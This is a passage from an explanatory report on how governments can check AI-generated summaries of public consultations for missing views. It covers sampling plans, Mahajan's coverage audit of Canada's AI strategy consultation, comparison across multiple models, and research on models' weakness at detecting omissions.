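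For consultations, the corresponding mistake is missing an argument because the submission containing it already has a theme, like the newer climate research in the fracking case or the dialysis point in submissions that also complain about the app. One solution is to sample unassigned points instead of unassigned submissions. The Department for Transport tried splitting answers into separate points while testing alternative designs for CAT. If a system also matched each point to a theme, "the unit will give my slot away" would remain unassigned even though the complaint about the app had a theme.

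### What "none of the above" shows about Consult

The "None of the above" option in the benefits consultation comes closest to an elusion test of a government tool. It is better than an ordinary elusion test in one respect, because reviewers checked answers that already had themes as well as those without.

The 4.5% rate that reassured the Incubator for AI about common themes is an average over 17 questions. The average would be the same if the rate were 20% on one question and 3.5% on the other 16, and a very common theme could then be missing from the first question. Publishing the rate for each question would show whether any of them had such a high rate.

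The option's name may also have lowered the count. If "difficulty using the app" was already ticked for a dialysis patient's answer, a reviewer might reasonably think "None of the above" didn't apply. "Something else as well" would have been a better label.

The figure offers very little reassurance about rarer themes. The Incubator's comparison of theme rankings doesn't help, because it excluded themes below 5% and couldn't have included one missing from the list anyway. Many arguments could be missing even when the rate is low. At 4.5%, each question had about 187 answers marked "None of the above" on average. If these contained 20 different arguments from about nine people each, a list of ten themes would cover only a third of the distinct arguments.

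The Incubator also compared the rate between groups, and found it was 4.41% for people who said they had a disability or health condition and 4.39% for those who said they didn't. This is evidence that the lists weren't leaving out disabled people's views more often overall. However, the lists could be missing different themes from each group at the same rate, and a small group such as dialysis patients would barely affect the figure for disabled people as a whole.

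The evaluation gives the number of these answers but not what they said, so the obvious next step is to read them. One question had 187. If a theme appeared in a tenth of those, reading fewer than 30 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding it. A random sample of all the answers to that question would need about 600 answers to give the same chance.

The department had generated the themes before the consultation closed, so the Incubator later had reviewers check another 200 answers to each question. This "dip test" gave an F1 of 0.849, which the Incubator took as a sign that the late answers had made little difference. A sample of 200 has a 95% chance of including a theme found in 1.5% of answers, so the test could have revealed new themes. But the Incubator reported only how well the mapping matched the reviewers' choices, not how often they chose "None of the above".

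### A plan for 20,000 submissions

Suppose a transport department proposes to replace rural buses with booked minibuses and receives 20,000 submissions, not counting identical campaign letters. It could divide its reading like this:

| What officials read | Size of pile | Number read | What they have a 95% chance of seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, before opening the AI's list | 20,000 | 300 | Any theme in 1% of submissions |
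| Random samples from five groups, also before opening the list | Varies | 60 each | Any theme in 5% of that group's submissions |
| Outliers flagged by software | 1,000 | 260 | Any theme in 1% of the pile (10 people) |
| Submissions with unassigned points | 900 | 260 | Any theme in 1% of the pile (9 people) |
| New random sample, checked against the finished list | 20,000 | 300 | Any missing theme in 1% of submissions |

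The five groups might be disabled people and carers, organisations, non-native English speakers, people who sent very short submissions, and people who sent very long ones. The total is 1,420 submissions, or about 7%. Reading them for a single question would take roughly 38 hours at the average pace of CAT's users. If officials notice only 64% of what they read, the smallest share they can reliably find in each row rises by about half.

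The last row shows whether the rest of the plan worked. If the 300 submissions contain no new themes, officials can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all submissions contain a theme missing from the list, again assuming that they notice the themes in what they read. If one submission contains a new theme, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and officials should add the theme to the list and search the other submissions for it.

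Suppose 20 people raise the dialysis problem, and all of them are among the 800 contributors in the group of disabled people and carers. Even if the software flags none of them, the two random samples and the sample from that group have an 89% chance of including at least one. Spending all 1,420 readings on a simple random sample would give a 77% chance. But if the 20 people were outside all five groups and the software flagged none of them, the plan would have only a 46% chance of including any of them, compared with 77% for the simple random sample.

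Neither approach reliably finds a point that only one contributor makes. A document like the residents' presentation in West Dulwich would have a 3% chance of appearing in the plan's two random samples. Officials therefore need to decide in advance which kinds of submission they will read in full, such as those with data or reports attached.

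## Checking the official summary against every submission

Reading a sample leaves most submissions unread, but software can compare every submission with the official summary and flag those that seem furthest from it. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) did this for a Canadian consultation on AI policy. The audit points to real gaps in the government's summary, but several of its headline figures don't hold up. One of these is its estimate that the summary represented contributors worse than six submissions picked at random would have.

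### Canada's AI strategy consultation

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, ran the consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025 to prepare a new national AI strategy. The official summary, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), reports more than 11,300 participants and more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The questions covered eight subjects, including research, business adoption, education and public trust. A task force of 28 experts also produced 32 reports.

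ISED first analysed the answers with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that detects keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built a classification pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The pipeline cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. ISED doesn't explain how it divided the work among the four models, or what happened when their outputs conflicted.

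Staff reviewed the results at several stages. They checked that the categories made sense and that the pipeline had a success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers into them. Outside researchers advised on the method and suggested using the task force reports to refine ISED's search for "meaningful minority opinions". Staff then drafted the summary from the pipeline's outputs, paraphrasing some passages and copying others. According to ISED, human review ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives".

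The 90% target can't support that claim. If the pipeline just met it, about 6,460 of the 64,600 answers could be in the wrong category, and most of those could express the same kind of view. The target also covers only the sorting. Staff then had to reduce thousands of sorted answers on each subject to a short passage. The passages on education and on public trust have six sentences and roughly 100 words each, so an answer could be sorted correctly and still not be reflected in the text.

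### What the critics found

ISED published the summary in February 2026, and several critics objected that it made contributors sound more united than they were. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Geist compared ISED's account of the task force reports with summaries of the same reports by ChatGPT and Perplexity. Geist found that the experts disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. ISED's account omitted most of this disagreement. ISED used the same approach for the public's answers, so it may have understated disagreement there too, but Geist's evidence covers only the 32 expert reports.

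In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost focuses on what ISED didn't disclose: which prompts, criteria and thresholds the pipeline used, how people checked its output, and which sentences a model wrote. The summary also contains conflicting recommendations without indicating how many people supported each, which Attard-Frost calls a "false consensus". These gaps make the summary hard to trust, but they don't show that it left out any particular view.

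The summary acknowledges disagreement in one place, a section on overall considerations that describes stakeholders as divided between optimism about AI and scepticism about its risks. The conclusion reports a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, calls this "a rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. The passage on public trust had reported that many contributors were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation with penalties, but the conclusion mentions neither the scepticism nor the penalties. ISED's web page about the consultation is even shorter, and its entry on education lists recommendations but none of the concerns from the full text.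 People who read only the conclusion or the web page would miss objections that ISED had recorded.

The technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. It found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about AI's harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms appeared in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided and that productivity might matter less to people than the summary suggested. It based the second conclusion partly on AI adoption being the second subject in the summary. But the summary's eight subjects follow the order of the questionnaire, so their order isn't evidence of how often people raised them.

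A keyword count also can't show what someone thinks about a subject. BetaKit counted words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as signs of concern about harm, so "Canada already leads in ethical AI" would count as concern. Some of the questions contained these words, including one on how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded", and contributors may have repeated them. The more important problem for finding omissions is that BetaKit started with four themes from the government's own summary. Its count could show that ISED had given one of them the wrong weight, but it couldn't find a theme that ISED had missed. When BetaKit asked how ISED had weighted the answers, the minister's office referred it to the summary and the published data.

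### How Mahajan scored the summary

Mahajan started from the submissions instead of the government's themes. The audit covered two of the eight subjects, education and public trust. Each had three questions, and Mahajan combined each person's answers to them into one text per subject. Removing very short, French, duplicate and off-topic texts left 2,496 on education and 2,757 on trust. These 5,253 texts came from 2,861 people, because many had answered on both subjects.

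An embedding model then converted every text and each of the six sentences in the official passage into a list of 3,072 numbers called an embedding. Texts that are close in meaning get similar embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

A submission's coverage score is its similarity to the nearest sentence of the summary:

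coverage = the highest of cos(submission, sentence 1), …, cos(submission, sentence 6)

Mahajan labelled a contributor "excluded" if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average for that subject. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.

To see which views had low scores, Mahajan grouped submissions with similar embeddings into clusters, nine for education and seven for trust. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, read the ten texts nearest each cluster's centre and gave the cluster a name. The names therefore describe the most typical submissions and may not fit the others.

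For a baseline, Mahajan picked six submissions at random, treated them as the six sentences of a summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Mahajan repeated this 2,000 times and averaged the scores, for comparison with the official summary's score.

Mahajan also measured the Wasserstein distance between the submissions and the summary. This measure treats each submission as a spadeful of earth and each of the summary's six sentences as a hole that must receive exactly a sixth of the earth. Submissions with similar meanings start close together. The distance is the least work needed to fill all the holes, and in Mahajan's version the work of moving each spadeful rises with the square of how far it moves. If all six sentences are about one popular concern, the earth from submissions about other concerns has to move a long way, which increases the distance.

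This measure has a drawback for anyone looking for rare views. If one of the six education sentences reported a concern that only 50 people raised, the measure would still match it with 416 submissions, most of them about something else. Giving a rare but important point its own sentence can therefore worsen a summary's distance. The coverage score doesn't have this problem, since any number of submissions can have the same nearest sentence.

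### One score worked by hand

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers without simple meanings, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In the bus consultation, let the numbers stand for how much a text concerns late arrivals, hospital care and the booking app. A dialysis patient writes mainly about losing a treatment slot if the minibus is late, with a brief complaint about the app, so the submission is (2, 2, 1). The summary has two sentences:

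- "Contributors worried about late arrivals and the booking app" is (4, 0, 3).
- "Some contributors found the app hard to use" is (0, 0, 1).

We find the cosine by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so the submission's length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The lengths of the two sentences are 5 and 1.

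- First sentence: (2×4 + 2×0 + 1×3) ÷ (3×5) = 11/15 = 0.73
- Second sentence: (2×0 + 2×0 + 1×1) ÷ (3×1) = 1/3 = 0.33

The coverage score is the higher of the two, 0.73. If the average across the consultation were 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold would be 0.50, and this patient would count as covered even though the summary never mentions dialysis. Adding the sentence "Patients could lose hospital appointments if the minibus is late" to the summary, with the numbers (3, 4, 0), would raise the score to 14/15, or 0.93.

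A submission can also be wrongly labelled "excluded". One that consists only of "Leave our bus alone" might score 0.40 and get that label, even if the summary reports that many people opposed the plan, because its wording and length are so different from the summary's.

### What Mahajan reported

| Measure | Education | Public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage compared with six random submissions | 9.1% lower | 8.0% lower |
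| Contributors labelled "excluded" | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| "Excluded" in the worst cluster | 78.6% | 88.1% |
| Concept precision | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Concept recall | 13.2% | 18.2% |

The worst cluster for education was critics of educational technology, and the worst for trust was people who distrusted oversight. Concept precision is the share of the summary's key phrases that appear in the submissions, and concept recall is the share of the submissions' key phrases that appear in the summary.

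Mahajan concluded from these results that the summaries created a false impression of consensus by using the public's vocabulary while leaving out most of its ideas, and attributed this to how AI models summarise varied opinions.

### Comparing the summary with random submissions

The random baseline has a large built-in advantage. Six submissions picked at random come from people answering the same questions as everyone else, usually in the same conversational style, while the official sentences are in the language of policy documents. Embeddings capture style as well as meaning, and they often place a statement close to its opposite because the two share most of their words. "I don't want AI in my kid's classroom" may therefore be closer to "I want more AI in my kid's classroom" than to "Respondents urged Canada to develop a national AI literacy strategy".

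Length also affects the comparison. A submission in this audit could combine answers to three questions and raise several subjects, while sentences in the education passage average about 17 words. Six whole submissions could therefore contain far more material than the summary they were supposed to be comparable to.

As a check on style, Mahajan planned to have a language model rewrite the official summary in a neutral style and score it again. The paper describes this check in its methods but reports no result.

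In a revised abstract of the same paper, Mahajan reverses the comparison, reporting that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The April figures of 9.1% and 8.0% therefore shouldn't be cited as evidence that ISED's summary was worse than random text.

### The share of people "excluded"

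The threshold largely determines the second headline result. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average, and Mahajan found 16.9% and 15.3%. If ISED had improved its summary enough to raise everyone's score by 0.2, the average and the threshold would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would still have been "excluded".

Mahajan tried other thresholds, and the results again stayed fairly close to a bell curve:

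| Threshold | Bell curve | Education | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation below average | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| One | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Two | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The public trust figures show a modest excess of very low scores, which may be worth investigating. Otherwise, we can learn almost nothing about the summary's quality from the overall rate of 16%. We can't tell from it whether 16% is high for a consultation, or whether any of those people's views are really missing.

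### Concept recall in a six-sentence summary

Mahajan's software extracted 30 key phrases from each official passage and about 2,270 from the submissions on each subject. If each summary phrase could match only one submission phrase, the highest possible recall for education would be 30/2,272, or 1.3%. Mahajan's recall of 13.2% represents about 300 phrases, so the matching rule must have let one summary phrase match many submission phrases. That rule raises the highest possible recall, but it still depends on the summary's length.

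Mahajan calls the gap between high precision and low recall "inconsistent with good-faith compression", arguing that a fair summary would score roughly equally on both. But with one-to-one matching and *m* matches, precision is *m*/30 and recall is *m*/2,272, so the two can be equal only if both are zero. An honest civil servant who read every submission but could write only six sentences would produce the same pattern.

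The coverage score can't distinguish leaving a view out from stating it in more general terms, so Mahajan also relies on concept recall. In the paper's example, a contributor's warning that "AI will destroy the teaching profession" becomes "concerns about job displacement" in the summary. The contributor's coverage score would be only moderate, although the summary kept part of the point. But concept recall has the same weakness, because none of the key words in the original appear in the general version. Neither measure shows whether the lost detail matters. It might here, since a minister could respond quite differently to a threat to teaching than to a general worry about jobs.

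### Labels from another language model

Mahajan had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each sentence had direct support in the submissions and whether it took the same position as the nearest submissions. The model judged everything five times, and Mahajan kept the results only if the runs agreed well enough. Agreement shows that the model is consistent, but its judgments could still be wrong. A separate study of AI summaries, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), found that general-purpose models' ratings of summaries had only a limited correlation with people's.

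Two of the labels look doubtful. In one case, the model labelled the sentence about "strong skepticism toward generative AI" as inferred, meaning that contributors hadn't directly said it. But the ten submissions nearest to that sentence had an average similarity of 0.69, the second-highest of the six sentences on trust, and the audit also found whole clusters of sceptical submissions.

The other doubtful label is on the official sentence saying that critical thinking and similar skills "were emphasized over narrow technical training". The contributors whose submissions most closely matched it wanted these subjects to replace AI-focused training altogether. The model labelled the sentence a reversal of their position, but it is better described as a weaker version. The difference still matters because a minister who read the sentence might add a critical thinking module to an AI course, when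 these contributors didn't want the course.

### Short and unusual submissions

The audit also suggests that summaries are less likely to include the views of people who write briefly or unusually. After statistical adjustment, the shortest fifth of submissions had coverage scores 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust. Submissions far from the centre of their cluster scored 0.010 lower on education and 0.006 lower on trust. Those with assertive language, such as "must" and "essential", scored 0.023 and 0.025 higher, respectively.

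In the data, assertive writers had higher coverage scores, and so did people who hedged, by a smaller margin. Mahajan reverses this result in the discussion, warning that people who use direct language "instead of" hedging face lower coverage.

Mahajan describes these as causal effects but says they are better read as structural, because education or policy expertise could affect both how people write and how well a summary covers them. A more basic problem is that, according to the paper's methods, word count was itself one of the characteristics held equal when estimating the effect of being short. That estimate requires comparing short and long submissions that are otherwise alike, and no short submission has the same word count as a long one. The same problem affects the estimate for unusual submissions, because distance from the cluster's centre was also held equal. The estimates must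 therefore rest on extrapolation, not on comparisons between similar submissions.

The result about unusual submissions also has a mechanical explanation, because Mahajan measured both unusualness and coverage with the same embeddings. A text that is far from other texts on its subject is likely to be far from any sentence summarising them, whatever the text says. The finding still has some use, since an unusual text may well contain an unusual argument, but a low coverage score can come from odd phrasing, a spelling mistake or a joke just as easily as from a point the summary missed.

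Of the 2,392 people who answered on both subjects, 154 were "excluded" on both. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect about 54. Mahajan takes this as a sign that AI summaries leave some people out because of how they write. That may be part of it, but someone who rejects AI in schools probably also distrusts the people regulating it, and would score low on both subjects because of those opinions. The data can't separate these explanations.

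### The critics whose views are missing

The best-supported finding is that low scores were much more common in some clusters than in others. The threshold fixes the overall share of "excluded" contributors at around 16%, but it doesn't determine who they are. If low scores had fallen at random, around 16% of each cluster would have been below the threshold. Instead, 78.6% of the critics of educational technology and 88.1% of the people who distrusted oversight were below it, compared with almost nobody in some clusters that agreed with official policy.

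The clusters stayed in the same order of exclusion at every threshold, and the same ones were still poorly covered when Mahajan used two other embedding models or slightly changed the number of clusters. The revised abstract still reports that low coverage was concentrated among criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and oversight.

Dissent only partly explains which submissions count as excluded, though. About half of a cluster concerned with transparency and regulation counts as excluded, although the first sentence of ISED's passage on trust mentions transparency. One sceptical cluster is almost fully covered. Wording clearly affects the scores, so an official can't use a cluster's exclusion rate to work out how many of its members' views are missing.

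Checking the summary against the submissions requires someone to read both. The passage on education begins by saying that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise, then recommends AI education in schools and universities. It lists job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency" among the concerns, but doesn't mention that some contributors objected to the use of AI in education itself. A reader would conclude that people disagreed, at most, about how to teach AI. Identifying this omission doesn't depend on the choice of a threshold or an embedding.

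The passage on trust is harder to judge. It reports strong scepticism about generative AI, so Mahajan's figure of 88.1% doesn't mean that ISED left out sceptics in general. But it also describes oversight bodies as "seen as essential" for protecting people's rights, without reporting that others distrusted oversight. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want a stronger regulator, while someone who distrusts the regulator may want the government not to adopt AI at all.

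Both groups rejected an assumption behind the questions. ISED had asked how to improve AI literacy and build public trust in AI, without asking whether to do either. Paul Nicolson had also rejected the premise of Haringey council's question. People who reject a question's premise are an obvious group to look for in any consultation, whether or not coverage scores are available.

These contributors may still be represented elsewhere in ISED's report. Mahajan compared each submission only with the six sentences on its subject, and the section on overall considerations mentions critics who warn of ethical, environmental and social harms. That gives them some recognition, but the minister wouldn't learn from it that people objected to AI in classrooms.

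### Whether AI caused the omission

Mahajan attributes the gaps to a "structural property of neural summarization", but the audit can't show this. Officials wrote the final text from the pipeline's outputs, and ISED hasn't disclosed who or what wrote each sentence. A model might have dropped the objections to classroom technology, or an official might have cut them while editing.

There was also no human-written summary of the same submissions, so nobody knows whether analysts limited to 100 words per subject would have covered these critics any better. Officials preparing a strategy to promote AI might well have treated opposition to AI as irrelevant, much as the civil servants in the fracking case reduced a specific argument to general opposition.

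Other evidence makes it plausible that the models contributed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about public issues and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The study scored summaries with a smaller model trained on people's judgements of summaries, rather than by distance between embeddings, so the weaknesses of Mahajan's coverage score don't affect it. But it doesn't show what happened in Ottawa, and models have improved since.

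For a department trying to fix its summary, the cause of the low scores matters less than whether a better summary was possible. The revised abstract offers some evidence that one was. Mahajan used software to select extracts from some of the submissions, up to the length of the official summary, and then tested them on submissions it hadn't used. Coverage improved both on average and for the people with the lowest scores, so lack of space doesn't fully explain those scores. However, the extracts had an advantage because they were in contributors' own style, and a minister may find a set of quotations harder to use than a summary.

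### Using coverage scores to choose what to read

Mahajan rightly treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. Officials can read the submissions in order, starting with those that have the lowest coverage. Across the two Canadian subjects, about 844 submissions were below the threshold. At the average pace of the Department for Transport's reviewers, one person would need about 23 hours to read them, or somewhat longer if the combined answers are longer than those the reviewers read.

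The list should come from more than one embedding model. Any two of Mahajan's three models agreed on whether a contributor was "excluded" in 86% to 91% of cases, but most of those cases were people neither model flagged. If each model flags 16% of contributors, those agreement rates mean a second model flags only 57% to 72% of the people the first one did. Officials who read everyone flagged by either of two models would read 20% to 23% of submissions instead of 16%, but they would depend less on the quirks of one model.

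They should also compare submissions with the whole official summary, not one passage, so that a point covered in another chapter doesn't look like an omission. Then a person has to decide what each low score means:

| What the reader finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The summary has the point in more general words, and nothing important is lost | Leave the summary as it is |
| The summary names the subject but drops the argument or its evidence | Restore what is missing |
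| The summary doesn't contain the point at all | Add it, and search the other submissions for it |
| The submission makes no point about the policy | Record the decision and move on |

Counting the submissions in each row would let officials estimate how many low scores are real omissions, which they can't do from the coverage score. If they don't have time to read every low-scoring submission, a random sample of these from each cluster is better than the lowest-scoring submissions overall, which may be mostly one-line replies.

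Submissions with high scores need checking too. The dialysis patient's submission in the worked example would never reach the list, because the complaint about the app raised its score to 0.73. Long submissions have the same problem, since one embedding represents all their arguments and a few familiar points can hide a new one. Splitting submissions into separate points before scoring them would help, as it does in the search for points that fit no theme. Officials would still need the random sample they read before opening the AI's output.

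Mahajan also removed 154 texts for being in French and 182 for having fewer than five words, so the audit's scores don't measure how the summary treated them. A department should deal with both groups separately instead of dropping them, since some embedding models work across languages and very short replies are quick to read.

Raising the average score shouldn't become a target, because officials could do that by copying contributors' phrases into the summary without adding any new arguments. If they use the scores to compare drafts, they should keep the threshold from the first draft, because one that moves with the average will flag about 16% of people however much the summary improves. Mahajan has released an open-source tool that recalculates the scores after each revision, but someone still has to judge whether a higher score reflects a better account of what people said.

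Mahajan's audit appeared on 22 April 2026, more than two months after ISED published its summary. Docto (2026) reports in *'No one asked for this'* that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the finished strategy in early June. Calculating the scores takes little time once a draft exists, so a department could do it before publication and still have time to read the submissions at the bottom of the list and change the text.

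## Using other models to find what one model missed

Coverage scores can't be calculated until a summary is finished. Officials can look for gaps earlier by having several language models label the same submissions separately, then reading those the models label differently.

A US rule set out which staple foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes buy food. In a comment on the rule, a convenience store worker objected that having to display a set number of each product would leave perishable food to spoil. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models name the comment's main argument in a word or two. GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium all gave some version of the burden on small businesses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave "Inventory waste". An agency using only one of the first three might not have learned about the waste.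 A majority vote like CAT's would also have dropped it, but a person would have read the comment if disagreements were sent for human review.

### Four models, one set of comments

Najera and colleagues ran the models on all 1,260 comments in the case, using five differently worded prompts. To check whether each model could tell support from opposition, they compared its answers with their own labels for 150 comments. All four models did well, averaging 93% to 96%, but the number of themes they produced varied widely, from an average of 137 for Mistral to 237 for GPT-5.4.

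A model's accuracy on stance (support or opposition) was a poor guide to how well it identified arguments. Mistral had the highest stance accuracy, but when the team gave the models a fixed list of categories, it chose the right one for only 41% of comments, compared with 70% for Gemini. A department that picked its model by testing stance would have ended up with the worst of the four at recognising arguments.

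Changing the model affected the themes more than changing the prompt did. Two lists from the same model with different prompts shared 13% of their labels on average, while lists from different models shared 3%. Both figures are low partly because this measure counts "Access Loss" and "Reduced Access" as unrelated. Still, a department that wants a second reading will probably get more variety from another model than from rewording the prompt.

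### Deciding what to read first

Najera and colleagues sorted the comments into four types, using the theme each model chose most often for a comment. They did this once with the models' own labels and once with 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for an earlier study of the same comments.

| Type | What the models did | With their own labels | With the experts' categories |
|---|---|---|---|
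| Consensus | All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary split | Divided between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep disagreement | Chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | Differed on whether the comment supported the rule | 6.3% | 8.7% |

When the models used their own labels, they disagreed on almost every comment, so the disagreements didn't help in deciding what to read. Some were only about wording. For one comment in the "deep" group, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access".

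The experts' categories cut deep disagreement to 12%, but Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. The models still chose different themes for 61% of comments. They could answer "Unknown" if a comment fitted no category, but they would put a comment that made one listed argument and one new one under the listed one, as with "None of the above" in the benefits consultation. Some of the fall must also come from removing differences in wording, and the study doesn't separate that from the suppression of real disagreement.

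Each model could choose only one main argument, so two models that noticed the same two arguments could still disagree about which was more important. Disagreement therefore often means that a comment makes several points, which is a good reason to read it even if no model missed one. With tools that can assign several themes, officials should instead look for submissions where one model found a theme that the others didn't.

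A sensible place to start is the stance disagreements, because at least one model may have misread the contributor. Deep disagreements come next, since these submissions are most likely to contain several arguments. With the experts' categories, these two groups make up 266 comments, or 21% of the total. There are too many binary splits to read in full, but officials can sample from each pair of themes that the models confused. They should also read a random sample of the consensus group.

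Removing duplicates first makes sense, because copies of a single letter that confuses the models could otherwise fill the top of the reading list. In this case, 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters, and the percentages in the table count every copy.

### A person reading alongside the models

Najera and colleagues also had a person label 40 of the comments, ten from each type. To limit anchoring, the annotator labelled them all before seeing any model's output, then saw the models' labels and could revise. The annotator changed 21 of the 40 labels. Twelve of the new labels were similar to one a model had already produced, and the other nine were framings that no model had produced in the first round.

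The models could also revise their labels after seeing one another's. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels and added no new framings. Llama, a much weaker model, added 12 new framings, so a new framing isn't necessarily better.

An annotator's label may reinterpret a comment rather than add an argument the models missed. In one comment, a trainee dietitian supported the rule because many families can't afford or find healthy food. The annotator first wrote that the rule "improves health of less-affluent people", then broadened this to "improves population health outcomes". The models' labels were mostly about access to healthy food. The annotator had interpreted the comment differently, but hadn't found a separate argument in it. The study also had only one annotator, so it can't show whether another person would have made the same changes. It is better evidence that people keep reinterpreting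 submissions after seeing the models' labels than that they catch omissions.

### When every model misses the same point

Comparing models can't reveal a point that all of them miss. If a dialysis patient's submission is labelled "difficulty using the app" by all four models, the submission goes into the consensus group, which officials read last.

The benefit of adding models depends on whether they miss different things. Suppose each of four models misses 30% of the arguments in a consultation. If their misses are independent, all four will miss the same argument only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But suppose instead that 20% of arguments are so oddly worded or unfamiliar that every model misses them, and that each model independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each model still misses 30% overall, but all four miss the same 20%. Testing each model separately would give the same score in both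 cases.

Officials therefore need to read some of the submissions in the consensus group. If a random sample of 300 contains no argument that the models missed, such arguments probably appear in fewer than 1% of the group's submissions.

The DOCKET study of US rulemaking gives some reason to expect different models to miss the same points. Spangher and colleagues asked five models from OpenAI and Meta to comment on 558 proposed rules, then compared their comments with those people had sent to the agencies. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made, and the models produced 27% to 40% of the claims that people made.

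The study breaks down argument types for only one model, GPT-5 mini. The model leaned towards procedural points and away from experience, and only 5% of its claims opposed a provision outright, compared with 30% of people's. Appeals to values such as fairness made up 4.5% of its claims and 27% of people's. If a model reads submissions with the same lean, it might turn an objection to the whole policy into a suggestion for improving it, much as the Canadian summary left out people who didn't want AI in classrooms.

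Four of the five models also agreed with labour unions less often than with any other group when both addressed the same point. However, Spangher and colleagues found that the models raised roughly as many of the unions' points as expected, after correcting for which rules unions comment on. Other commenters seem to side with unions less often too, although that comparison rests on very few cases.

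These results apply only partly to summarising. The models wrote their comments without seeing the submissions on the rule, whereas a model that summarises a consultation has them all. Lack of information explains some of the gap, since giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%. We therefore can't tell from the study how often a model would overlook a dialysis patient's point while reading it.

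The results apply more directly to a shortcut officials might be tempted to take, giving a model the proposal and asking it which arguments to look for. Judging by these models, the list would contain many procedural points and few from experience. Asking the model to play different people might not help much. When Spangher and colleagues told models to write as a labour union or an industry group, the models produced more of the claims people had made, mostly because they wrote more claims overall. The roles changed the models' stance much more than their arguments.

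### Why a model's confidence is a poor guide

The Department for Transport tested whether token probabilities could flag CAT's wrong mappings and found that they didn't. A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. If the method had worked, officials could have read the submissions where the model gave its chosen theme a low probability, which would have been cheaper than using other models to find doubtful answers.

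Even reliable probabilities would help only with themes already on the list, so they couldn't reveal a missing dialysis theme.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses probabilities differently. It changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary the same, and measures how much the model's probability for that summary falls. If officials changed "dialysis" to "physiotherapy" in the submissions and the probability stayed the same, the summary probably didn't cover the dialysis point. But someone has to choose which fact to change, so the method can only check omissions that someone already suspects.

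### Asking a model what is missing

Another approach is to give a second model the submissions and the summary and ask what the summary left out. Models have been much worse at finding omissions than at spotting material that shouldn't be there.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was an early, simple test of whether models can find missing text. It removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and computer code, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 0.71, and GPT-4.1 had 0.49. The three models tested on finding inserted lines instead scored at least 0.86. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a summary with only a few gaps may be especially hard to check. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism,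 which links each piece of text to other relevant pieces, has nothing to link to where text is absent. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the scores considerably, but officials would have to know where the gaps are to do that.

An experiment on medical notes by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) is closer to checking a summary, because the notes reword what people said. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they made pairs of notes on the same doctor's appointment, one correct and one with a single error, and had a model score each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of this check, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Repeating the check with the same model did little to fix this weakness. In the best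 version, combining the scores from eight runs raised the result for omissions only from 58.5% to 63.4%.

It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. With a single prompt covering both steps and extra time to reason, the model flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. In a version that used more compute, the model made the list without seeing the note. This version flagged 25% and 3%, and it named the missing fact, which makes a flag much quicker for a person to check.

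*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why this works. It found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. When models reviewed answer keys with planted errors, they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Finding a missing item means doing the original task again. With a list of facts, the reviewer can instead check whether each fact is there.

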